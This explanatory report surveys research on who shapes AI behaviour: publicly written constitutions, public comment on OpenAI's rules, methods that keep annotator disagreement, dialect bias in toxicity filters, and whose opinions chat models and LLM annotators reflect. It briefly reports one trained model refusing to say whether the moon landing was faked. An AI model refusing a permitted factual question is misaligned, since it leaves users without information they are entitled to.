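|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in annotators' comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, in annotators' comparisons | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which work like chess ratings. The difference in helpfulness was well within the margin of error. The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and would mean people preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The paper labels this measure inconsistently, once as "harmfulness", so it is safer not to rely on which model came out ahead.

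The model trained on the public's constitution gave answers to American opinion surveys that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues suggest that the constitution's emphasis on impartiality made the model decline to give an opinion more often, which survey respondents seldom do. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they behave themselves, so following the public's rules is a different goal from giving the public's answers.

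The model with the public's constitution was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. The researchers wrote prompts like this to bring out differences between the constitutions, so such contrasts would be less common in ordinary use.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the rules changes the model, but weaker evidence that the public had to write them. Anthropic's staff could have added principles about impartiality and disability themselves, and the model might have been just as unbiased. The case for asking the public is that the staff had not emphasized those ideas as much, although they had no obvious reason to oppose them. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not measure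 how much results vary between training runs, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

The participants did not fully represent the American public. Huang and colleagues matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race because the recruitment company did not track it. They also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would cause little bias, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But that figure suggests the filter may have excluded a large minority, who could have had different worries about chatbots.

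The researchers made other choices that affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They then merged similar proposals and reworded the winning ones as instructions for a model. They also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve, so someone who voted for both honesty and kindness could not say which should take priority when the truth would hurt.

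### Public comments on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has asked the public about rules it had already written in its Model Spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave. In the exercise reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their rankings. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

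OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI notes that the document leaves room for interpretation, and that the model applying it had previously learned from data on human preferences. Where the rules are vague, the model could have relied on what it had learned about people's preferences, which would raise agreement without bringing the rules any closer to public opinion. OpenAI also chose the prompts and used language models to write the answers, so participants could not raise other subjects or propose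 other answers.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher read the participants' comments, and a model suggested changes and checked whether they improved agreement. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not be sure it had understood their views correctly.

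Staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content, but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants judged one conversation at a time, and a person who sees no harm in a single persuasive message may not be considering the effect of a million. The public could advise on the rules, but OpenAI kept the final decision and most readily accepted changes that clarified its existing principles.

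OpenAI did not train one model on the old rules and another on the revised ones, so the exercise cannot show whether public input changed what the company's models do. It did collect people's reasons for their preferences, which most preference datasets lack. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 of the prompts. Participants wrote many of these criteria, and at least one participant rated each.

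A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants' criteria included explaining the relevant Islamic context and avoiding religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Both criteria had positive average ratings. The shorter version includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but none for explaining the Islamic context.

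To check whether the criteria reflected more than the original participants' tastes, the researchers tested them with 297 new people from 31 countries and 685 returning participants. When the criteria gave one answer a higher score than another, people in both groups preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The full and shorter versions predicted these choices about equally well, which is convenient for a developer who wants a few clear rules. But the test measured how well the criteria predicted typical choices, so it could easily miss what a minority lost in the shorter version. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

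## Method comparisons: voting disagreement away or keeping it

Majority voting can cancel the effect of recruiting a diverse pool of annotators, so the main alternatives keep the outvoted labels for training. Some of these methods produce perspectivist models, which predict how particular annotators or groups would label an item instead of predicting one correct label.

### One message, five methods

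Suppose the forum asks ten people about the donkey message, and seven call it toxic. All seven are among the eight annotators aged 40 or over. The other older annotator and both younger ones chose "not toxic". Half of the forum's users are under 40.

Majority vote gives the message the label "toxic", and a soft label gives it a target of 0.7. Repeated labelling trains the model toward the same target as the soft label by putting the message into the training data ten times, seven times as "toxic" and three times as "not toxic". The ten penalties add up to ten times the penalty for the soft label, so the main difference is that repeated labelling gives more weight to messages with more labels. Soft labels and repeated labelling both record how many people disagreed but not who they were, so the model cannot learn from these labels that the message divides people by age.

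A model can instead have one output per annotator. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built such a model from BERT in *Dealing with Disagreements*. A shared part processes the message, and a small separate layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. Each layer learns only from the messages its annotator labelled, while the shared part learns from all of them. If the model learns the ten annotators' habits well, it will predict seven "toxic" labels and three "not toxic" ones for a similar new message. The forum can still take a majority vote after seeing the split.

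Jury learning lets the forum choose whose predicted labels count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) combines a language model with the kind of recommender system used for films. The combined model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would label a message, using the text, the annotator's past labels and traits such as age. The forum assigns, say, twelve jury seats to people with particular traits. The model then draws many juries that fit and reports the verdict of the median jury.

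Suppose the model predicts that seven in eight of the dataset's older annotators would call the donkey message toxic, and that none of the younger ones would. A jury of six older and six younger people could never reach a majority for "toxic". With eight older and four younger jurors, about 74% of juries would vote "toxic".

Reweighting adjusts the labels to match a population before training. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the older annotators and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the younger ones. A younger person's label therefore counts four times as much as an older person's. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by copying labels. In this example, each younger annotator's label would appear four times, for a total of sixteen labels, seven of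 them "toxic".

| Method | What the forum gets for the donkey message | Verdict at a threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A training label of 1.0 | Toxic |
| Soft label or repeated labelling | A training target of 0.7 | Toxic |
| One output per annotator | Seven predictions of "toxic", three of "not toxic" | Toxic |
| Jury of six older and six younger people | At most six of twelve votes for "toxic" | Not toxic |
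| Reweighting to half older, half younger | A training target of 0.44 | Not toxic |

The jury and the reweighted labels lead to the same verdict because both give younger people half the influence. The forum could change the jury immediately, but would have to retrain the model to change the label weights.

As in the earlier reweighting example, both verdicts depend on a few people, here two younger annotators. If 40% of younger users found the message toxic, two of them chosen at random would both say "not toxic" 36% of the time. The true share of all users who found it toxic would then be about 64%, and the seven older annotators would have agreed with the majority after all. Across thousands of messages, some of these chance errors cancel out.

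### How well the alternatives work

These methods are hard to compare fairly, partly because keeping every label can also mean training on more examples, as in Ali and colleagues' test.

Davani and colleagues used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of 18 annotators labelled each post for hate speech. The researchers scored models by how well they predicted the majority label, on an F1 scale where 100 is perfect. An ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. The model with one output per annotator scored 59.5, although it never trained on the majority labels.

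A possible reason is that majority votes can be inconsistent. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different trios of annotators, one may be labeled hate speech and the other not, even though each annotator might have given both posts the same label. A model that learns from individual annotators' labels can pick up that consistency.

Giving each annotator a separate output requires many labels from each person. When the researchers trained 18 entirely separate models, the score fell to 53.5, and training took 158 minutes instead of about 22. On a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit posts, the model with a shared part scored higher than the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, it scored higher on four of the six, though the two models' scores still overlapped across runs.

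One method groups annotators who tend to agree and gives each group its own model output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this predicted labels better than majority vote or one output per annotator. The groups are based on how people label, so the client does not need to know anyone's age or race.

Jury learning can work with fewer labels per person because it also learns from the labels of similar annotators. Gordon and colleagues tested it on a toxicity dataset with 17,280 annotators, most of whom had labelled only 20 comments. An ordinary model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding information about annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also including their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Among the racial groups tested, the average error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

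The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. Non-white people held about three quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share in the dataset. Most moderators wanted equal representation, and the form offered seven racial categories, only one of which was "White". The form's categories therefore probably influenced the juries, since a different list of races would have changed what counted as equal representation.

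These juries changed 14% of the verdicts compared with an ordinary classifier, but some of the changes may come from the new type of model rather than from who sat on the jury. Running a jury with the dataset's original mix of annotators through the same system would have separated the two effects. There was also no outside standard for judging whether the changed verdicts were better.

Eckman and colleagues tested reweighting in a simulation based on the 3,000 tweets from the experiment on screen layouts. They invented two equally common types of people, one less likely than average to find a tweet offensive and one more likely. The gap between the types ranged from 10 to 60 percentage points. Models trained on pools with too many of the first type predicted probabilities further from the share of people who took offence, and the error grew with the gap. Reweighting the pools by copying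 the second type's labels removed almost all of this extra error.

It made hardly any difference to yes-or-no predictions of offensiveness. In the most skewed pool, three quarters of the annotators were of the first type, so by the bias formula given earlier, the average label was at most 15 points too low. With a threshold of 50%, that bias would misclassify only tweets that 50% to 65% of people found offensive. A client who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the bias, and a client who needs only yes-or-no predictions may not gain much by correcting it.

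For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying labels clearly improved results only on tweets that split annotators fairly evenly. The simulation also made reweighting look easier than it is, because type alone determined how the annotators differed. In a real project, weighting by age helps only if age affects the labels and the client knows both each annotator's age and the population's age distribution.

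### Whether keeping disagreement makes models fairer

*On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) tests the intuition that a model trained on minority views would treat minorities better. It compares majority vote with four methods that use every label, including soft labels and repeated labelling.

The researchers used two datasets, SBIC and TAG. In SBIC, three crowd workers judged whether each social media post was offensive, and the groups were the kinds of people a post targeted, such as a race or gender. TAG contains about 11,000 requests for help sent to Justice Connect, an Australian legal charity. An average of 5.5 lawyers sorted each request into areas of law, and the groups were the people asking for help, such as older people or those on low incomes. The lawyers' agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45),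 but the researchers and the charity found that many of the disagreements were reasonable.

To measure fairness, Kurniawan and colleagues compared a model's performance on texts that involved a group with its performance on all other texts. They divided the worse result by the better, so 100% means equal performance. They calculated this ratio for each group and label, then averaged the ratios.

| Dataset and model | Majority vote | Repeated labelling | Soft labels |
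|---|---|---|---|
| TAG, OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) | 62.3 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| TAG, RoBERTa (about 100 million) | 67.3 | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| SBIC, OLMo 2 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| SBIC, RoBERTa | 42.9 | 41.9 | 48.5 |

Models trained on every lawyer's label were clearly fairer and also classified requests more accurately. The table shows no statistically significant differences for SBIC, and one of the other two methods made RoBERTa significantly less fair.

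These results depend on how one averages the groups' scores. Suppose a model scores 90% for one group and 50% for another. The ordinary average is 70%. Someone who cares most about the worst-treated group can use a generalised mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = −10, the average falls to 54%. With p = 10, it rises to 84%, which mostly reflects the better-treated group.

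Kurniawan and colleagues therefore tried thousands of random combinations of p and of weights for the groups and labels. For most models and methods, majority vote was significantly fairer in fewer than 30% of these configurations. But keeping all the labels was significantly fairer in at most about a quarter, and the rest showed no clear difference. Each method had three training runs, so the tests could easily have missed real differences.

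When the average emphasised the lowest scores, majority vote was significantly fairer about half the time. The researchers describe the two approaches as comparable in this case, which seems too favourable to keeping disagreement, since people often want fairness out of concern for the worst-treated group. In the final abstract, they limit the benefit of keeping disagreement to "certain configurations".

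The minority labels seem to have caused the improvement in TAG. The researchers varied the minority's influence by raising each label's vote count to a power before converting the counts to shares. With a 7 to 3 split, squaring the votes gives 49 to 9, which raises the majority's soft label from 0.70 to 0.84, while taking square roots lowers it to 0.60. Fairness was lowest when the soft labels resembled majority votes and highest when the researchers left the shares unchanged. Increasing the minority's influence further brought no additional gain. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that the outvoted lawyers may have had rare specialisms that mattered to particular clients. If so, their votes reflected knowledge the majority lacked rather than a difference in taste.

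Neither dataset can show whether a model reflects the views of minority annotators more faithfully, because the fairness score did not use annotators' backgrounds. Its groups were the people a post targeted or the people asking for help.

### People with unusual opinions

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) collected 46 English datasets, hid some of the labels in each, and measured how well 15 algorithms predicted them. For each annotator, they also calculated how often other people labeled the same text differently and what share of the texts the annotator had skipped.

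The algorithms predicted a person's ratings less accurately the more that person disagreed with others. With the full rating range set to 1, the squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement. If a typical person's squared error were 0.10, the algorithms would miss that person's ratings by about 32 points on a 100-point scale. They would miss by about 39 points for someone whose disagreement was two standard deviations higher.

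Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the algorithms were not significantly worse at predicting people who had given fewer labels. This need not contradict the trouble Davani and colleagues had with annotators who had labelled little, because separate outputs were only one of the six families of algorithms compared, and other families can rely more on what annotators have in common. Lowmanstone and colleagues also did not remove anyone's labels to test the effect, so their result does not prove that withholding labels is harmless.

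A perspectivist model can underrepresent a minority opinion even when the data includes that minority's labels. Where the model has too little data about a person, it relies on patterns learned from other people, and few of them resemble someone with rare views. If the model wrongly predicted that one of the three dissenters would call the donkey message toxic, the split would become 8 to 2. The forum could therefore give dissenters seats on a jury and still underrepresent their views. They might still be better off than under majority vote, which would give them no influence on that message.

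Some of the extra error may come from random clicking rather than differences of opinion. Annotators who click at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm could predict their labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to have removed such annotators.

They suggest that creators who want accurate predictions should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense if annotators disagree because the instructions are vague. But if they see the messages differently, stricter guidelines would improve the score by removing the differences a perspectivist model is supposed to learn.

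### Whether it helps to know annotators' demographics

When a model has few labels from a person, that person's age or race might help predict their views. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by fine-tuning Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators. The labels covered five tasks, such as judging politeness and offensiveness. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

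Demographics slightly improved the model's predictions of how known annotators would label new texts. Annotators' identification numbers helped much more, and adding demographics to them brought no further gain. Demographics made almost no difference when the model predicted the labels of annotators absent from its training data.

The researchers found out why by comparing annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data with annotators who shared theirs with many others. Demographics clearly helped the model predict labels for the first group, but not consistently for the second. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns how she labels rather than how Hispanic women label in general.

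Zhang and Çöltekin's *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using seven or eight traits together. On a hate speech dataset, their best model reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for a model with one output per annotator. But combining more traits also gives more people a unique profile. Of the dataset's 2,316 annotators, 2,315 appeared in the training data, so practically everyone in the test set had also been in training. The gain could therefore come largely from the traits identifying individual annotators. The model with one output per annotator was also at a disadvantage, since many annotators had supplied only about 20 labels.

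Wang and colleagues tested whether information about annotators' demographics helped language models predict individuals' labels, the average label within a demographic group and the average label from everyone who labelled a text. They gave some models only instructions and trained others on labels. They also had some versions reason about how the annotator's background might affect the answer. In the table, higher accuracy and lower error are better.

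| Model and information | Individuals: balanced accuracy | Groups: squared error | Population: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, text only | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Instructed, with demographics | 0.589 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Instructed, with demographics and reasoning | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained, text only | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained, with demographics | 0.580 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
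| Trained, with demographics and reasoning | 0.565 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Demographics did not improve predictions for individuals, which agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues, but they clearly improved estimates of averages. The earlier example, in which 40% of group A and 60% of group B take offence, can explain both results. A model that ignores groups predicts 0.5 for everyone. For one person from group A, its expected squared error is 0.25, and correctly predicting 0.4 only lowers this to 0.24, because people within the group differ so much. For the average of 100 people from group A, those differences mostly cancel out, so predicting 0.4 instead of 0.5 lowers the error from 0.0124 to 0.0024, or by 81%.

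Part of the gain for the whole population probably arises because profiles make the model's answers vary, even if they change the wrong people's answers. A model that sees only the text has the same information about every annotator, so it will tend to give them all the same yes-or-no answer. If 70% of people took offence and it answers "yes" for everyone, its estimate is 100%. Any profile that changed some of those answers would bring the estimate closer. Wang and colleagues also found that models overestimated agreement when they saw only the text. They estimated that fewer than 10% of people would take offence at 37% of the texts, when this was true of only 17%. With demographics, the models made such estimates for about 26% of texts. Giving the models randomly assigned profiles would have shown how much of the improvement came from including any profile at all.

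When the models had to reason about an annotator's background, their answers partly reproduced which groups were generally quicker to take offence. Without that step, they usually predicted that background would make no difference. They were much weaker on exceptions, such as a text that offends a group that is normally hard to offend. On these, the best result was less than four percentage points above chance.

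The forum could therefore use demographics to estimate what share of its younger users would object to the donkey message, though the estimate may not change what the forum does. When Wang and colleagues predicted only whether most people would find a text offensive, adding demographics raised balanced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### The case for voting first

Some disagreement is error, which is one objection to keeping it. Suppose everyone agrees that "Thanks, that fixed it" is harmless, but each annotator has a 5% chance of clicking the wrong button. The soft label for "harmful" would then average 0.05, while a majority vote of five annotators would be wrong only about once in 900 messages. For clear items like this, majority vote produces better labels.

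Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that treating variation as noise ignores real differences of opinion and questions with several plausible answers. Gordon and colleagues cite an estimate that when a comment is classified as toxic, more than a third of annotators disagree on average, even after allowing for noise. So it makes sense to check annotators' work for errors, but the possibility of error is a poor reason to discard every minority label.

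Checks on annotators need care, because a client who removes people for disagreeing eliminates disagreement just as a majority vote would, only earlier. According to *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checks that don't depend on agreement about difficult items, such as including a few items that any attentive person would get right, or looking at how long people take.

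Another objection is that some questions have a correct answer. If seven doctors see a fracture and three do not, the patient still either has a fracture or doesn't. Fleisig and colleagues reply that people disagree even on apparently factual tasks, for instance because the same object has different names in different regions. Such disagreement is a reason to fix the question, but it does not make every answer right. The lawyers' labels are a better reply, because there the minority may have had the relevant expertise. When a client can find out the answer, it should, and comparing that answer with the original labels will show which annotators were right. When it can't, a soft label of 0.7 can still be a reasonable measure of how sure anyone should be.

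The most practical objection to keeping disagreement is that a product still has to act one way or the other. The forum must either hide the donkey message or leave it up, and somebody will be unhappy. But if it keeps the disagreement, it can decide later and with more information. It could use different juries for a gaming channel and a support group, and it could send divided cases to a human moderator. In Davani and colleagues' hate speech test, the variance of the predicted labels, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.17 when the model was wrong about the majority's label and 0.05 when it was right. The donkey message, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, would be an obvious candidate for review.

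This flexibility has drawbacks. Moderators' time is expensive, and whoever chooses the jury can keep changing its makeup until it gives the verdict they want. Fleisig and colleagues also note that researchers still have few ways to judge a model's single output except by comparing it with an averaged label, so a forum that replaces majority vote will need its own standard for a good decision.

Keeping individual labels also creates a privacy risk. Orlikowski and colleagues' model could use a combination of four ordinary traits to recognize individual annotators, and a person with access to the data might be able to do the same. A file of labels with demographics attached could then reveal what an identifiable annotator thinks about race, religion or sex. Soft labels avoid most of this risk because they do not record who gave which answer, but this also means the forum could not use them to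 choose a jury.

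## Audits of released systems: whose judgments they reproduce

Most people affected by a filter or chatbot never see the labels it was trained on. They can still audit the finished system by giving it chosen texts and checking whether it treats some writers worse than others, or matches some people's judgments better than others'.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), the audit that made the subject widely known, reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English, and its speakers do not consider the second one toxic.

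### Why classifiers flagged a dialect

Sap and colleagues examined two datasets often used to train hate speech classifiers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000, both labelled by crowd workers. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, based on which words were typical of tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

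The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted how often it applied these labels to tweets that the annotators had labelled as something else.

| Training data | Wrongly flagged, African American English | Wrongly flagged, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset ("offensive") | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger dataset ("abusive") | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The annotators had not applied these labels to these tweets, so the classifiers were adding errors of their own, probably because the data contained few harmless tweets in African American English. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset matched the annotators on 94.3% of all the tweets in the dialect but wrongly flagged 46.3% of those they had not labelled offensive. Both figures can be true only if the annotators had labelled at least 87% of the tweets in the dialect offensive. A classifier trained on such data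 can score well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) traces part of this imbalance to how researchers choose tweets for labelling. Davidson had helped create the smaller dataset by searching Twitter for terms from a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search collected too many tweets written in that dialect. The imbalance began before any annotator saw a tweet, though the annotators' judgments may have made it worse.

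Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five datasets and tested them on millions of tweets by people whose language a statistical model associated with either Black or white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave the Black-aligned tweets a negative label more often. In the largest gap, a classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Better-informed annotators, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, labelled one of the datasets, but its classifier still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often, perhaps because the tweets in that dataset also came from a keyword search.

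Neither team had independent labels showing how many of the tweets were abusive. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same reclaimed slur, most of the gaps shrank, and two classifiers labelled the white-aligned tweets as hate speech slightly more often. Sap and colleagues also tested tweets by people who had stated their race, rather than inferring race from language. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 20.0% for Black authors' tweets and 13.5% for white authors' tweets, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 2.1 when the researchers grouped tweets by dialect.

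Perspective's scores were also much less correlated with African American English in random samples of everyday tweets (about 0.05) than in the two toxicity datasets (0.31 and 0.45). On a large platform, even a weak correlation could mean that a filter wrongly hides many posts.

### What a note about dialect changed

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which annotators learned a text's dialect, comes from the same paper. Sap and colleagues had three groups of crowd workers label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, one saw the text and its likely dialect, and one saw the text and the author's likely race. The table gives the share of definite "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

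| Information shown | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", all these changes were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether annotators themselves took offence.

Besides getting context from the note, annotators read in the instructions that certain words "are considered harmless in African American English", so some may simply have followed a rule. The distinction may not matter to a client who wants fewer false alarms, but the experiment does not prove that annotators had misunderstood the dialect before. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels.

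Adding Black annotators without such a note might change less, because the Black annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* rated posts in this dialect much as white annotators did.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Dialect still affects some filters. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model, gave African American English an average score 1.8 times its score for Standard American English. For "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8. These ratios do not show how many posts a filter would hide. If the average scores were 0.09 and 0.05, for example, the ratio would also be 1.8, but a forum that hides everything above 0.5 might hide hardly any posts in either dialect. Ghimire therefore stresses the operator's choice of threshold.

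*Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit of five commercial filters using more than five million queries. It concludes that the filters flag too much legitimate speech and miss hate speech aimed at particular groups.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that auditors should always measure both false alarms and missed harmful messages. A filter that cannot process Arabic and flags nothing in it has no false alarms in that language, so it would look perfectly fair to an auditor who counted only those. They tested five open systems, ranging from a list of keywords to two recent language models built for moderation, in eleven languages. The task was to separate harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable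 systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

The varieties they tested did not include African American English, but they describe an earlier test in which two commercial services and two other models labelled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. The same models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Their training data probably contained many harmless swear words and few friendly uses of slurs, which would be the same problem as in the 2019 datasets.

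### Whose opinions chat models give

Chat models can prefer one dialect without flagging anything. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English, and that grammar was the strongest trigger. Another language model had produced the Standard American English versions by translating tweets, so the six models may have preferred them partly because they read like a model's own writing. The researchers designed their measure to remove most of this effect.

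Other audits ask whose opinions a chat model's answers resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For questions with ordered answers, they used this measure:

similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

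The distance is the average number of steps the answers must move along the scale for the two distributions to match. Suppose a model always picks the lowest of five options, while half of a group picks the lowest and the other half picks the next one up. The distance is then 0.5, and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875.

Santurkar and colleagues found that language models' answers to opinion polls differed from the US population's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated people, and poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people. The groups these models matched most closely were similar to the crowd workers OpenAI had described. The workers' judgments may therefore have shaped the models' answers, but the lean could also come from text on the internet,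 a lot of which is written by liberal graduates. The models tested are now several generations old.

A larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), introduced the Community Alignment preference dataset. The study compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers did. Recruiting varied annotators can't solve this problem, because annotators can only choose between the answers they see.

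Suppose a model gives a secular answer to a moral question 90% of the time and a religious one 10% of the time. Two independently generated answers will include one of each kind only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In the other 82% of pairs, both answers are of the same kind, so a religious annotator cannot record a preference for religious answers. With four answers to choose from, all four will still be of the same kind 66% of the time.

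The study's remedy is "negatively correlated sampling", in which generating one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. A simple way is to ask the model for a set of answers that reflect different values. Training methods captured people's varied preferences significantly better when they used such sets. The researchers used the approach to collect nearly 200,000 comparisons.

### Language models as annotators

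Clients increasingly use language models instead of people to label data. Studies disagree about whose labels the models reproduce, although several used the same data.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the comments and emails in POPQUORN, the dataset labelled by a representative American sample. Both models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators'. For offensiveness, the distance also grew with annotators' age, by about 0.1 points per decade. For politeness, the models were much further from people who had not finished high school, but that result is based on only 76 of 11,151 ratings. Overall, demographics explained little of the variation, and the researchers found no clear default persona.

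Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, combined five datasets containing 219,359 labels. They averaged each demographic group's labels for every text and correlated the averages with the models' ratings. The only gap that appeared in every dataset was between white and Black annotators.

Part of that gap comes from the size of the groups. In POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.67 with white annotators' averages and 0.42 with Black annotators' averages. Based on the reliability figures calculated earlier for this dataset, the smaller number of Black annotators would alone lower the correlation from 0.67 to about 0.43. But group size cannot explain everything, because in one dataset the models matched a small group of Hispanic annotators slightly better than the large white group.

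Comparing individual labels avoids this problem. Alipour and colleagues found that the odds of a model matching a Black annotator's label were 0.93 times the odds of it matching a white annotator's, or 0.89 times after they accounted for other factors. If a model matched 60% of white annotators' labels, it would match about 58% of Black annotators' labels by the first ratio and 57% by the second.

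Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested three models with three prompts on four datasets and concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. The models agreed more with white annotators than with non-white annotators in the two POPQUORN datasets but less in a third, and the fourth did not record race. However, the comparison combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could hide a gap affecting only Black annotators.

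In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models with the similarity measure above and reached a more worried conclusion. On average, the models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Every model matched college-educated annotators best, but the models matched men and women almost equally well.

| Study | Models | Gap between white and Black annotators |
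|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Models 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators, on a five-point scale |
| Alipour and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Odds of matching a Black annotator's label 0.93 times as high |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 12 models trained to follow instructions | Models about 0.19 points further from Black annotators, on a five-point scale |
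| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Not measured separately |

The 0.19 in the table is the researchers' similarity gap of 0.047 multiplied by the four steps of the scale. The true figure is probably lower, since the gaps shrank when the researchers compared equal numbers of annotators. All four studies used POPQUORN, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

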